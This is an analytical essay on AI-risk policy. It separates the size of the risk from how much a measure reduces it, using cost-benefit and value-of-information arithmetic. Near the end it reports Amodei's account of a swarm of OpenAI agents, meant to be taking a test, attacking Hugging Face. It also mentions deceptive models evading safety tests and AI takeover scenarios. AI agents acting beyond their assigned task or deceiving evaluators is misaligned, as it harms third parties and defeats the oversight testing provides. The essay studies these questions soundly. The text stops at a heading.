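# Disputes over the size of AI risk and disputes over whether measures reduce it

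## What is the difference between the two disputes?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse it or because it escapes human control. People who debate what governments and companies should do about this disagree on how likely the catastrophe is and on whether a proposed law, treaty or safeguard would make it less likely. The first question filled the news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), his post drew over 110 million views, and millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely exchange percentage estimates of the chance of human extinction. Such an estimate isn't enough to decide how to vote on a bill, because that also depends on whether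 the bill would reduce the risk.

Two legislators can agree on the size of AI risk and still disagree about whether a bill would reduce it. Suppose the bill would require developers of the most capable AI models to pass an outside safety test before each release, and both legislators put the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next twenty years at 10% if the bill is rejected. One votes for it because she expects the tests to catch most dangerous models. The other votes against it because he thinks nobody yet knows how to write a test that a deceptive model would fail, doubts that inspectors would notice a company that cheated, and expects some developers to move their riskiest work to countries with weaker rules, where an accident is more likely.

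Two of their colleagues put the chance of disaster at 1% and 30%, yet both vote yes because they agree that the tests would cost little and cut the risk by a third. Even the one who puts it at 1% thinks that lowering the chance of such a large disaster by a third of a percentage point is worth the money. If both had thought the tests useless, both would have voted no.

The figures of 10%, 1% and 30% are *risk levels*, meaning the probability of a stated catastrophe within a stated period if the measure under discussion does not come into force. A *measure*, which much of the literature calls an "intervention", is any law, agreement, company practice or technical safeguard meant to reduce a risk. Its *effect* is the share of the risk it removes. Tests that cut a 30% risk to 20% have an effect of one third, and the same effect would cut a 1% risk to about 0.67%.

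The legislator who votes no despite a 10% risk disputes the measure's effect. His doubt about writing the test concerns *tractability*, which is whether people can design, adopt and carry out a measure with the means they have. His doubt about the inspectors concerns *enforceability*, which is whether anyone can detect and deter breaches. His fear that developers will move abroad is a fear of *backfire*, a negative effect in which the measure increases the risk it was meant to reduce.

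### How far apart the estimates are

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In September 2026 he replied to Coxon that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance at over 10% within the next decade, in a post quoted by Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. The same week Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers not to worry about extinction within five years, but agreed that AI carries many real risks. Yann LeCun, once Meta's chief AI scientist and now head of AMI Labs, went further. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, and he gave no time limit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told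 Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", without specifying what would happen or by when.

Surveys can define the risk more strictly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a standing expert panel's estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the chance of a disaster linked to AI that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI rapidly comes to match or surpass the best humans by 2030, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. Hubinger's 10% is the chance that everyone dies within ten years, while the panel's 10% is the chance of a disaster that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is rapid.

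Experts' estimates vary widely with the event they are asked about. The median expert on the same panel gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Changing the event can also shrink a disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes an earlier exercise, in 2023, in which the institute brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 people worried about it. The two groups' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by about 20 percentage points. For a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave 30% and the worried group gave 40%.

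Differences of definition do not explain all of the spread. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 5%, a mean of 16.2%, and a middle 90% of answers from 0% to 70%. The question stated no time period, so some respondents may have had decades in mind and others centuries, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide range. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10–20%, has called such figures a "wild guess".

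### What a "probability of doom" leaves out

People in the field often ask one another for their "p(doom)", the probability of doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some mean literal extinction, and others the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that many experts give no time period, and that their figures depend heavily on what they assume about the course of AI development, the difficulty of alignment and the response of institutions. A questioner can specify the event and the date, but the assumption about institutions is harder to deal with, and it causes the most trouble when the figure has to inform a vote.

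People who estimate the size of AI risk usually try to predict what will actually happen, which depends partly on what people do about the danger. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The panel's median expert also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Forecasts like these already take into account laws that nobody has passed. Low estimates can also depend on the assumption that people will adopt protective measures. Park (박, 2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, reported that in Seoul in October 2026 LeCun dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction and opposed slowing development, but also said that AI is safer to build than a jet aircraft once proper safety standards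 exist. Such standards are a measure to reduce risk, and his remark leaves open how safe he thinks AI would be without them.

A reader's comment beneath the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) illustrates the problem with an asteroid. The numbers here are added. Astronomers find a large asteroid that will certainly hit the Earth unless someone diverts it. Engineers have a mission ready that has a 99% chance of success, and everybody expects it to fly, so an accurate forecast puts the probability of impact at 1%. If a legislator sees that forecast, decides the mission is a waste of money and cancels it, the probability rises to 100%. The forecast was accurate, but it assumed the mission would fly, so it was the wrong figure for deciding whether to cancel it. The relevant figures were the 100% risk without the mission and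 the 99 percentage points by which the mission would reduce it.

The same confusion is harder to spot with AI. Suppose Ann thinks the risk is 46% if governments do nothing more and 1% if they respond well, and that they have an 80% chance of responding well. Her overall forecast, or p(doom), is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 46%, or 10%. Ben thinks the risk is 10% whatever governments do. They have the same p(doom), but Ann thinks a good response would cut the risk by 45 percentage points, while Ben thinks it would make no difference. They also disagree about how high the risk is in each case. One commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* objects that such a figure gives people a feeling of futility, as if it were a constant of physics, when human behaviour could change it dramatically.

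The remedy is a *conditional forecast*, an estimate of a risk on the assumption that a stated event happens or a stated measure is in force. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, tried a version of this at Harvard. They took the question from the 2023 survey and told their audience to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The median answer of the 89 people they tracked was in the 40–60% band before the talk and the 60–80% band after it, compared with 5% for the researchers in the 2023 survey. Kestin and Soares say that the added wording may have raised the answers. The size of that effect is unknown, because people who choose to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not a random sample.

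MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* came closer to separating the size of the risk from the effect of measures to reduce it. In it, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add nothing specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of damage by 2030. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of such an outcome under business as usual. Under pragmatic mitigations, five risks remained above 10% and all 24 remained above 5%. The experts evidently expect mitigation to reduce the risks, but not nearly enough. However, the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario doesn't specify which measures it includes, so a legislator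 can't use the result to estimate what a testing bill would do, and nobody has yet checked the expected drop against events.

A conditional forecast can also mislead if its condition is not itself a measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the risk by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is fast and 2% if it is slow. But a law to slow AI down would not necessarily remove four fifths of the risk. Progress might be slow because the technology is hard, and that world would differ in many ways from one in which governments held back technology that was ready. Similarly, an estimate can fall over time without any measure having worked. The philosopher Toby Ord separates two kinds of good news about climate change. Scientists found the climate less sensitive to emissions than they had feared, which showed that the risk had been lower all along. People also cut emissions below what they would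 have been, which lowered the risk and is evidence that a measure worked.

The reader who proposed the asteroid example thought that this whole approach fails for AI. We can estimate the risk from an asteroid while leaving out human action. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies make their systems controllable as part of making them useful, so there is no clean "no mitigation" world to compare with. This is a good objection to asking for *the* risk from AI. It is weaker against a question about one bill, because the comparison is then with a world where the bill fails and everything else continues, including the safety work companies would do anyway. That baseline is uncertain, but it still gives us something to compare the bill with. A bill that mostly requires what companies already do will have a smaller effect than its text suggests.

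Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for many years, would stop using p(doom). *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* gives the question he would ask instead, which is what minimum policy would prevent extinction. That moves the conversation from risk levels to measures. Commenters on the post objected that the question was unclear about whose policy is meant, that several measures might work together where none would suffice alone, and that any policy leaves some probability of disaster. One commenter thought the useful numbers were mostly conditional forecasts, meaning the chances of a bad outcome given certain facts about how AI behaves and a certain strategy for reducing the risk.

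### Three strengths of the claim

A measure's effect and the level of risk are different quantities, but that alone doesn't show that policy choices depend on the effect. To establish the modest claim that they *sometimes* do, we need only one real case in which people accept the same risk level, for the same event and period, but disagree over a measure because they expect different results from it. *What Are the Real Questions in AI?*, an essay on the factual assumptions beneath AI policy, describes a likely candidate. The proposal A Narrow Path calls for an international system of AI oversight to avert extinction. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also expects superintelligence to be dangerous and militarily decisive, but he thinks any agreement to slow down would be unstable because a three-month lead might win everything. Much of this disagreement is about enforceability,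 though the case is imperfect because the two sides have not given the same probability for the same event. The modest claim seems very hard to defeat, because a critic would have to show that every such disagreement comes from a hidden difference about the risk or about values, such as how much liberty or growth a person would give up for safety.

Showing that a measure's expected effect *often* decides whether people support it requires counting cases. The best evidence would come from asking the same people, across many measures, how large they think the risk is, how much effect they expect each measure to have, and how they vote. The claim would be stronger if expected effect predicted votes among people with similar estimates of the risk. Evidence against it would be that those estimates predicted nearly every vote, or that opponents who called a bill unworkable still opposed it after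 amendments had met their objections. There are already some signs against the claim. *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* puts the size and timing of AI's impact first among its questions, and suggests that opponents of regulation generally think AI won't be that big a deal. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, sort experts by what they expect AI to bring: dominance for whoever builds it first, human extinction, or the replacement of human labour within a recognisable economy. If people's policies simply follow from their doctrine, arguments about whether a measure would work have little influence on which policies they support.

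The boldest claim is that a measure's effect *usually matters more* than the risk level. Testing this requires comparing the two on the same scale, such as how many votes would change if everyone learned the true value of each. The spread of risk estimates counts heavily against the claim. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which an AI expert at the 75th percentile gave a 12% chance of extinction by 2100, at least a hundred times the figure from a superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) at the 25th. If a measure reduces the risk by a given proportion, a hundredfold difference in the risk level means a hundredfold difference in the harm averted. In the claim's favor, an effect can be negative, unlike a risk level. A measure that adds to the risk is bad if the risk is 1% and worse if it is 30%, so people who disagree about whether a measure raises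 or lowers the risk will not resolve their dispute by agreeing on the risk level.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position shows why it matters whether a measure raises or lowers risk. They think risk forecasts are too unreliable for policy and want governments to choose measures that help even if the risk is negligible. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Another reader fairly asked how they could know that if forecasts are so poor. Distrusting everyone's estimates of the risk doesn't support any particular estimate of a measure's effect, so the claim that a measure would backfire needs evidence as much as the claim that it would improve safety.

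## When does the size of the risk settle a policy choice, and when does the effect of the measure?

Cost-benefit analysis combines the size of a risk and the effect of a measure in one short formula. Call the risk level *p*, the loss if the catastrophe happens *L*, the effect of the measure *e* and its cost *C*. If nobody adopts the measure, the expected loss is p × L. The measure removes a share e of that loss, which is worth p × L × e, and whoever wants the benefit has to pay C:

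net benefit = p × L × e − C

The measure is worth having if the result is above zero. L and C must be in the same unit, such as dollars. They must also cover the same period as p, so a risk over twenty years goes with twenty years of costs. C includes both what people pay and what they give up, such as the useful products that a testing law delays.

Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, applied the formula to measures meant to stop hijackers from flying an airliner into a building, as happened on 11 September 2001. Nobody knows how often terrorists would try this again, so they calculated how high p would have to be for the measures to pay for themselves. A measure breaks even when p × L × e = C, so the *break-even probability* is C / (L × e).

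They put the loss from one attack at $50 billion. A light barrier that blocks the way to the cockpit whenever its door opens in flight would cost $13.5 million a year for the American fleet and foil an extra 5% of hijackings. It breaks even if the yearly chance of an attack is 13.5 million / (50 billion × 0.05), or about 0.5%, which is one attack every 200 years. Arming pilots cost $22 million a year and foiled an extra 2%, so it breaks even at a yearly chance of about 2%. The Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on flights, cost $1.2 billion a year and foiled about 1%, so it would break even only at a rate of 240%, or more than two attacks a year.

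If one official expects an attack once a century and another expects one once a decade, both should still buy the barriers and scrap the marshals. Their disagreement matters only for arming pilots, because the break-even probability for that measure, 2% a year, lies between their estimates of 1% and 10%. Resolving a dispute about the size of a risk can settle a choice only if the break-even probability falls between the disputed figures.

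Solving the same equation for e gives the smallest effect that would justify the cost, C / (p × L). Even for the official who expects an attack every ten years, the marshals would have to foil 24% of hijackings to justify their cost, but the highest figure in Stewart and Mueller's range was 2%.

The two supporters of the AI testing bill put the risk at 1% and 30%, and both expected the tests to reduce it by a third. Suppose the catastrophe is a loss of 1,000. If the tests cost 2, the break-even probability is 2 / (1,000 × 1/3), or 0.6%, and both vote yes. If the tests cost 5, the break-even probability rises to 1.5%. The supporter at 1% should now vote no, even though their estimate of how well the tests work hasn't changed.

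### Risk and effect multiply

The risk p and the measure's effect e are multiplied together, so doubling either one doubles the benefit, and neither inherently matters more. Comparing changes in percentage points can hide this. With a risk of 2%, an effect of 50% and a loss of 1,000, the benefit is 10. Adding one percentage point to the risk raises the benefit to 15, while adding one to the effect raises it only to 10.2, because one point is half of the original risk but only a fiftieth of the original effect.

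The division between risk and effect depends partly on which attempts are counted. In Stewart and Mueller's model, the other layers of security, from no-fly lists to locked cockpit doors, already foil 93% of hijackings, and the new barrier raises that to 98%. The barrier therefore stops 5% of all attempts, or 75% of the 7% that get past everything else. Using the 75% as the effect means counting only that 7% as the risk, so risk multiplied by effect is the same either way. An advocate who quotes the 75% alongside the total number of attempts is crediting the barrier with foiling hijackings that the other layers already foil.

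Adding the two quantities instead of multiplying them can give absurd results. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, describe a scale on which the US Department of Homeland Security gave a possible target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, then added up to 20 for the likelihood of one. A vulnerable, important building could qualify for protection even if it had no chance of being attacked. Mueller and Stewart also searched the department's publications and found one numerical estimate of how much a measure reduced risk, and nothing on the likelihood of an attack beyond words like "high" and "persistent".

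The same product appears in work on AI. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, models a society that divides its income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. The best ratio of safety spending to consumption equals the effectiveness of the spending, times the risk, times the value of a life measured in years of consumption. Jones first makes cautious assumptions: spending 1% more cuts the risk by 0.01% of its current level, the risk is 1%, and the rest of an average American's life is worth 180 years of consumption. The ratio is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of its income on AI safety.

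With fuller assumptions, the best share to spend on safety is 15.8%, but it can also fall to zero. In Jones's approximation, the first dollar spent on safety brings about three dollars of benefit. That dollar would bring about 60 cents if the spending were one-fifth as effective, or 30 cents if the risk were one-tenth as large. Cutting either the effectiveness or the risk by more than about two thirds brings the benefit below a dollar, so the best amount to spend is zero.

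### What makes one count for more

The size of the risk and the effect of the measure are not fully symmetric, because an effect can be negative and a probability can't. Suppose a measure costs 5 and the potential loss is 1,000. One legislator thinks the measure reduces the risk by 10%, and another thinks it increases it by 5%. If both put the risk at 2%, the first expects a net benefit of −3 and the second −6, so they both vote no and may never notice that they disagree about the effect. If both become convinced that the risk is 20%, the first expects +15 and the second −15, so they vote differently.

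Jones's model assumes that more spending always lowers the risk. In ten million runs with randomly drawn assumptions, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of income and was zero in 33% of runs. When Jones raised the upper limit on the risk from 2% to 10%, that share fell to 13%. The ranges used for the random draws are themselves assumptions, and allowing for spending that raises the risk would presumably make zero the best amount in more runs.

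A low enough risk can also settle the matter alone. If p × L is smaller than C, even a measure that removed all of the risk would cost more than the expected loss it prevents. With a loss of 1,000 and a cost of 5, that happens at any risk below 0.5%. Of the two forecasters Narayanan and Kapoor contrasted, the AI expert, who puts the risk at 12%, should accept any measure with that cost that removes more than about 4% of the risk. The superforecaster, who puts it at 0.12% or less, expects a loss of at most 1.2 and should reject any measure with that cost, so even a successful trial would not bring the two to agree.

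That example also shows why the quantity that people know less precisely, as measured by the ratio between the high and low estimates, tends to matter more. Estimates of effect that are all positive would have to run from, say, 0.5% to 50% to match the hundredfold gap between those two forecasters. But even a very wide spread doesn't change the policy choice if every estimate lies on the same side of the break-even point, as with the air marshals.

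When measures cost the same and act on the same risk, their ranking doesn't depend on p. The difference between their net benefits is (p × L × e₁ − C) − (p × L × e₂ − C), which equals p × L × (e₁ − e₂), so as long as there is some risk, the measure with the larger effect has the larger net benefit. A foundation with a fixed sum for reducing one AI risk can therefore compare equally expensive projects without agreeing on a p(doom). It would still need p to decide whether any of them was worth funding, or to compare a project on AI-assisted bioweapons with one on loss of control, since those are different risks.

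The size of the risk matters again when the measures differ in cost. Suppose, again with a loss of 1,000, that a light rule costs 5 and removes 10% of the risk, while a strict one costs 20 and removes 25%. The light rule breaks even at a risk of 5%. The strict rule costs 15 more and removes 15 percentage points more, so it becomes the better choice at 15 / (1,000 × 0.15), or 10%. People who put the risk below 5% should want neither rule, those who put it between 5% and 10% the light one, and those who put it above 10% the strict one, even if they all agree about what each rule would do. But the extra effect of the costlier option can be so small that the size of the risk hardly matters. Stewart and Mueller considered buying the barriers, doubling the armed-pilot programme and cutting the air marshals by three quarters. Keeping all the marshals would cost $900 million a year more and foil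 another 0.1% of hijackings, which would be worth the money only if there were 18 attacks a year.

A very cheap measure can be worth its cost even if p is small. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) compares AI with asteroids, for which the odds are much smaller. The chance that an asteroid destroys the United States or a substantial part of it is about 2.4 in a million per year, or 24 in a million over ten years. Chevalier guesses that NASA's planetary defence work has halved this risk, at a cost generously estimated at $3 billion. Valuing the lives of 340 million Americans at Jones's figure of $7.5 million each gives a loss of about $2,550 trillion. The break-even probability is then $3 billion / ($2,550 trillion × 0.5), or 2.4 in a million over the ten years, which is a tenth of the estimated risk.

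Lowering a measure's cost reduces the effect needed to justify it just as much as it reduces the risk needed, but a low cost can't justify a measure that does harm. NASA's programme also has a tested remedy, since its DART spacecraft changed the path of a harmless asteroid in 2022. Chevalier notes that the means of reducing AI risk are much less well defined.

### What it would be worth to find out

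People who don't know p or e can ask which to investigate first. The *value of information* is the benefit of learning an uncertain quantity before choosing. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains that, for a decision-maker who cares only about the average outcome, the usual measure is the expected monetary gain. This is the average result of making the best choice for each possible answer, minus the average result of the best choice made without the information.

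Take the disputed measure again, with a loss of 1,000 and a cost of 5. The risk is 2% or 20%, the effect is +10% or −5%, and all four combinations are equally likely. The net benefits are:

| | Effect +10% | Effect −5% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk 2% | 2 − 5 = −3 | −1 − 5 = −6 |
| Risk 20% | 20 − 5 = 15 | −10 − 5 = −15 |

With no further information, adopting the measure yields (−3 + 15 − 6 − 15) / 4, or −2.25. Rejecting it yields 0, so the legislature rejects it.

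- **Learning the risk.** If it is 2%, adopting yields (−3 − 6) / 2 = −4.5, and the legislature still rejects. If it is 20%, adopting yields (15 − 15) / 2 = 0, no better than rejecting. The result is 0 either way, so the information is worth 0.
- **Learning the effect.** If it is +10%, adopting yields (−3 + 15) / 2 = 6, and the legislature adopts. If it is −5%, adopting yields (−6 − 15) / 2 = −10.5, and it rejects. Half the time it gains 6 and half the time 0, an average of 3. Since it would have had 0 without the information, the information is worth 3.

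This legislature should be willing to pay up to 3 for a trial that reveals the measure's effect, but nothing for a perfect forecast of the risk alone. The forecast would become useful after a successful trial, because the legislature could then avoid the loss of 3 in the case where the risk is only 2%. That case comes up a quarter of the time, so adding the forecast to the trial is worth another 0.75.

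Now suppose that earlier trials have narrowed the effect to 8% or 12%, with everything else as before:

| | Effect 8% | Effect 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk 2% | 1.6 − 5 = −3.4 | 2.4 − 5 = −2.6 |
| Risk 20% | 16 − 5 = 11 | 24 − 5 = 19 |

Adopting yields (−3.4 − 2.6 + 11 + 19) / 4, or 6, so the legislature adopts the measure without further research.

- **Learning the risk.** If it is 2%, adopting yields (−3.4 − 2.6) / 2 = −3, and the legislature rejects and gets 0. If it is 20%, adopting yields (11 + 19) / 2 = 15. The average of 0 and 15 is 7.5, which is 1.5 more than 6, so the information is worth 1.5.
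- **Learning the effect.** At 8%, adopting yields (−3.4 + 11) / 2 = 3.8. At 12% it yields (−2.6 + 19) / 2 = 8.2. The legislature adopts either way and averages 6, exactly what it had before, so the information is worth 0.

The break-even point explains both results. In the first example, the average effect is 2.5%, so the break-even probability is 5 / (1,000 × 0.025), or 20%. Neither possible risk is above that, so learning the risk can't change the decision from no to yes. In the second example, the average effect is 10% and the break-even probability is 5%. That lies between the two possible risks, 2% and 20%, so learning the risk can change the decision. The average risk in both examples is 11%, which makes the break-even effect about 4.5%. Learning the effect can therefore change the decision in the first example, where the possible effects are −5% and +10%, but not in the second, where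 both possible effects, 8% and 12%, are above break-even.

In the first example, learning the risk is only just worth zero, because the higher risk of 20% is exactly the break-even figure. If the higher risk were 30%, learning the risk would be worth 1.25 and learning the effect 5.5. Much of the gap between the two values comes from the possibility that the measure does harm. If the worse effect were zero instead of −5%, learning the risk would be worth 2 and learning the effect 2.5. All these figures also assume that p and e are independent, and they would change if, for instance, measures tended to work worst where the risk is highest.

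### When the loss depends on the risk

So far L has been a fixed number. For human extinction, some philosophers include the loss of every future generation in L, which then depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. Thorstad (2023) shows in *High risk, low reward* that this dependence can remove the risk level from the calculation.

The simplest version gives every century of human existence the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives the present century, it gains v for this century, with a 1 − r chance of gaining v for the next, a (1 − r)² chance for the one after, and so on forever. The expected total, v × [1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …], is v / r. At a risk of 20% per century, surviving this one is worth five centuries of existence, and at 2% it is worth fifty.

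Suppose a measure removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries alone. The risk falls from r to (1 − f) × r, so the chance of survival rises by f × r. Multiplying that by the value of surviving gives:

f × r × (v / r) = f × v

The size of the risk cancels out of the value of reducing it. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries, and halving a 2% risk adds one point to the chance of a future worth fifty centuries. Both gains equal half a century's value. In the earlier formula, p is r, e is f and L is v / r, so L is inversely proportional to p.

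A measure that removes a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Cutting a risk from 2% to 1% is worth half a century, while cutting it from 20% to 19% is worth a twentieth of one. Thorstad also considers the case where the value of a century grows over time. Removing a tenth of the risk is then also worth less when the risk is high, because humanity is less likely to reach the more valuable later centuries.

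If this model described AI risk, it would strongly support the view that effects matter more than risk levels. A legislator who put the risk at 1% and one who put it at 30% would place the same value on a bill that cut it by a third. But the model assumes that someone who sees a 30% risk this century expects the same risk in every later century. Most people who fear AI don't think this. They tend to hold some version of what Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period.

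Let the dangerous period last N centuries with risk r in each, and let the risk afterwards be q per century. A safe future is then worth S = v × (1 − q) / q, which is 999 centuries if q is 0.1%. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is now worth:

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × S

The first term covers value during the dangerous period and never exceeds f × v. The second multiplies the extra chance of surviving this century, f × r, by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safety beyond. The risk no longer cancels. The 20% column below, apart from its first row, repeats Thorstad's results for f = 10% and q = 0.1%, and the 2% column applies the same formula. (Thorstad's prose gives 160 centuries for the two-century case, but the formula and the paper's own table give 16.)

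| Length of the dangerous period | Risk 2% per century | Risk 20% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Forever | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 2 centuries | 2.0v | 16.0v |
| 10 centuries | 1.7v | 2.8v |
| 50 centuries | 0.8v | 0.1v |

If the danger passes within two centuries, a risk ten times as high makes the measure eight times as valuable. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, the higher risk makes the measure less valuable, because humanity would almost certainly die out in a later century anyway. The measure is most valuable when the risk per century, r, equals 1/N, where N is the number of centuries the danger lasts. If the danger lasts only one century, the ordinary formula applies and the benefit is proportional to the risk.

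Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so soon. Those who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and later technology will be even more powerful. Some have suggested that the risk will fall because humanity will become wiser, richer societies will buy more safety, or settlers on other planets will survive a disaster on Earth. Thorstad thinks none of these would reduce the risk quickly or strongly enough, and that a superintelligent machine able to control all life on Earth would hardly be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

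But the paper sets aside the version of the argument that matters most for AI policy, which is that AI itself could end the danger by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the other risks. Jones, for instance, models AI risk as a danger that humanity faces once rather than every century. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, objects instead that even if the risk of extinction is constant, it might be far below 0.1% a year, which would make addressing any single threat more valuable.

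The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell thinks that Thorstad's doubts would not be enough even if they were reasonable, because a 1% chance that the stakes are enormous makes them enormous on average. The figures in the table partly support this. If we give 1% credence to a two-century danger and 99% to a constant risk, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth 0.99 × 0.1v + 0.01 × 16v, or about 0.26v, and most of that comes from the scenario with 1% credence. Removing a tenth of a 2% risk is worth about 0.12v. A tenfold difference in the risk roughly doubles the value of the measure, so the risk level matters again, though less than it would if the danger were certain to be short.

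Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, replies that nobody has justified giving the time of perils hypothesis a 1% probability. The versions that produce very high values require the risk to be 10–20% this century, to fall by a factor of ten thousand or more within a few centuries, and to stay low for perhaps a million years. Thorstad sees no more reason to start this combination at 1% than to do so for the theory that everyone in the future will have to listen to endless Christmas carols. Yetter-Chappell answered in the comments that the carols theory is far less credible than a time of perils, and that the original point concerned how expected value works. The point about expected value is sound, but it doesn't establish how probable the hypothesis is. For AI, that depends a good deal on whether controlling the first superintelligent systems would make later ones easier to control,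 which no one has yet been able to observe.

A government can avoid most of this argument by counting only the people alive today. The loss from their deaths, L, doesn't depend on the risks in later centuries, so the benefit of a measure rises in proportion to p. Jones arrives at an average of 8.1% of income without placing any value on future generations, and Thorstad accepts that some efforts to prevent extinction may be worth their cost for the benefit of people alive today alone.

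## Do people who agree about the size of AI risk agree about policy?

Some people who agree about how dangerous AI is want opposite policies, while others who disagree widely about the danger support the same measure. Clear examples are rare because few people who propose AI policies give a probability for a clearly defined event, and even fewer say how much they expect a law to reduce that probability.

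### Shared alarm, different policies

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Eli Lifland have fairly similar views of the danger from AI. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years and, in one of its two endings, wipe out humanity. Both men think AI may soon be able to build its own successors and that letting this happen unchecked would be reckless.

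Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants governments to slow the most advanced work but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the world would lose great benefits, and he believes companies can build AI safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, so that the United States gains time and shows China it is serious about a joint slowdown. He would resume the work only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing.

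Much of this disagreement is about what the measures would achieve. One of Amodei's proposals is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Lifland likes the idea, but his group's modelling suggests that it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians with a wide spread, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

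Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. By Lifland's estimate, the waiting period would provide a few months of that time, although Amodei would let a government agency extend the period. Lifland also doubts two years would be enough. He thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence, and because the American lead over China is far shorter, China would have to slow down too.

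Leopold Aschenbrenner shares the alarm but distrusts any such agreement, and would rather the United States build advanced AI first. So three people who are worried about AI favor three different policies: halting, slowing down, and winning the race. But they may not be equally worried. If safety needs many more years of work, as Lifland thinks, then the risk without that work is presumably higher than Amodei believes. Lifland's reply contains no percentage to compare with Amodei's vague 25%, so part of their disagreement about the effect of safety measures could be a disagreement about the size of the risk.

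People who work at the same company and see much the same evidence also disagree about policy. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, but only some of the staff want to stop training new ones.

Amodei changed his mind about slowing AI development because he came to expect more benefit from it. His case offers another kind of comparison, since it holds one person's values and temperament roughly constant. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the pause others proposed in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their flaws to prepare for dangerous AI was like studying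 human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026, he thought the models had become worth studying and a slowdown would allow useful research.

However, Amodei also gives two reasons that are about the size of the risk. The first is that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which were meant to be taking a test, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within 6–12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had already moved from asking for transparency to asking for binding rules, because he thought the risks had arrived. The benefit of a measure is the size of the risk multiplied by the proportion of it that the measure removes. By his account both had gone up, so we can't tell from his case which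 of them changed his policy.

### Different risk estimates, same measure

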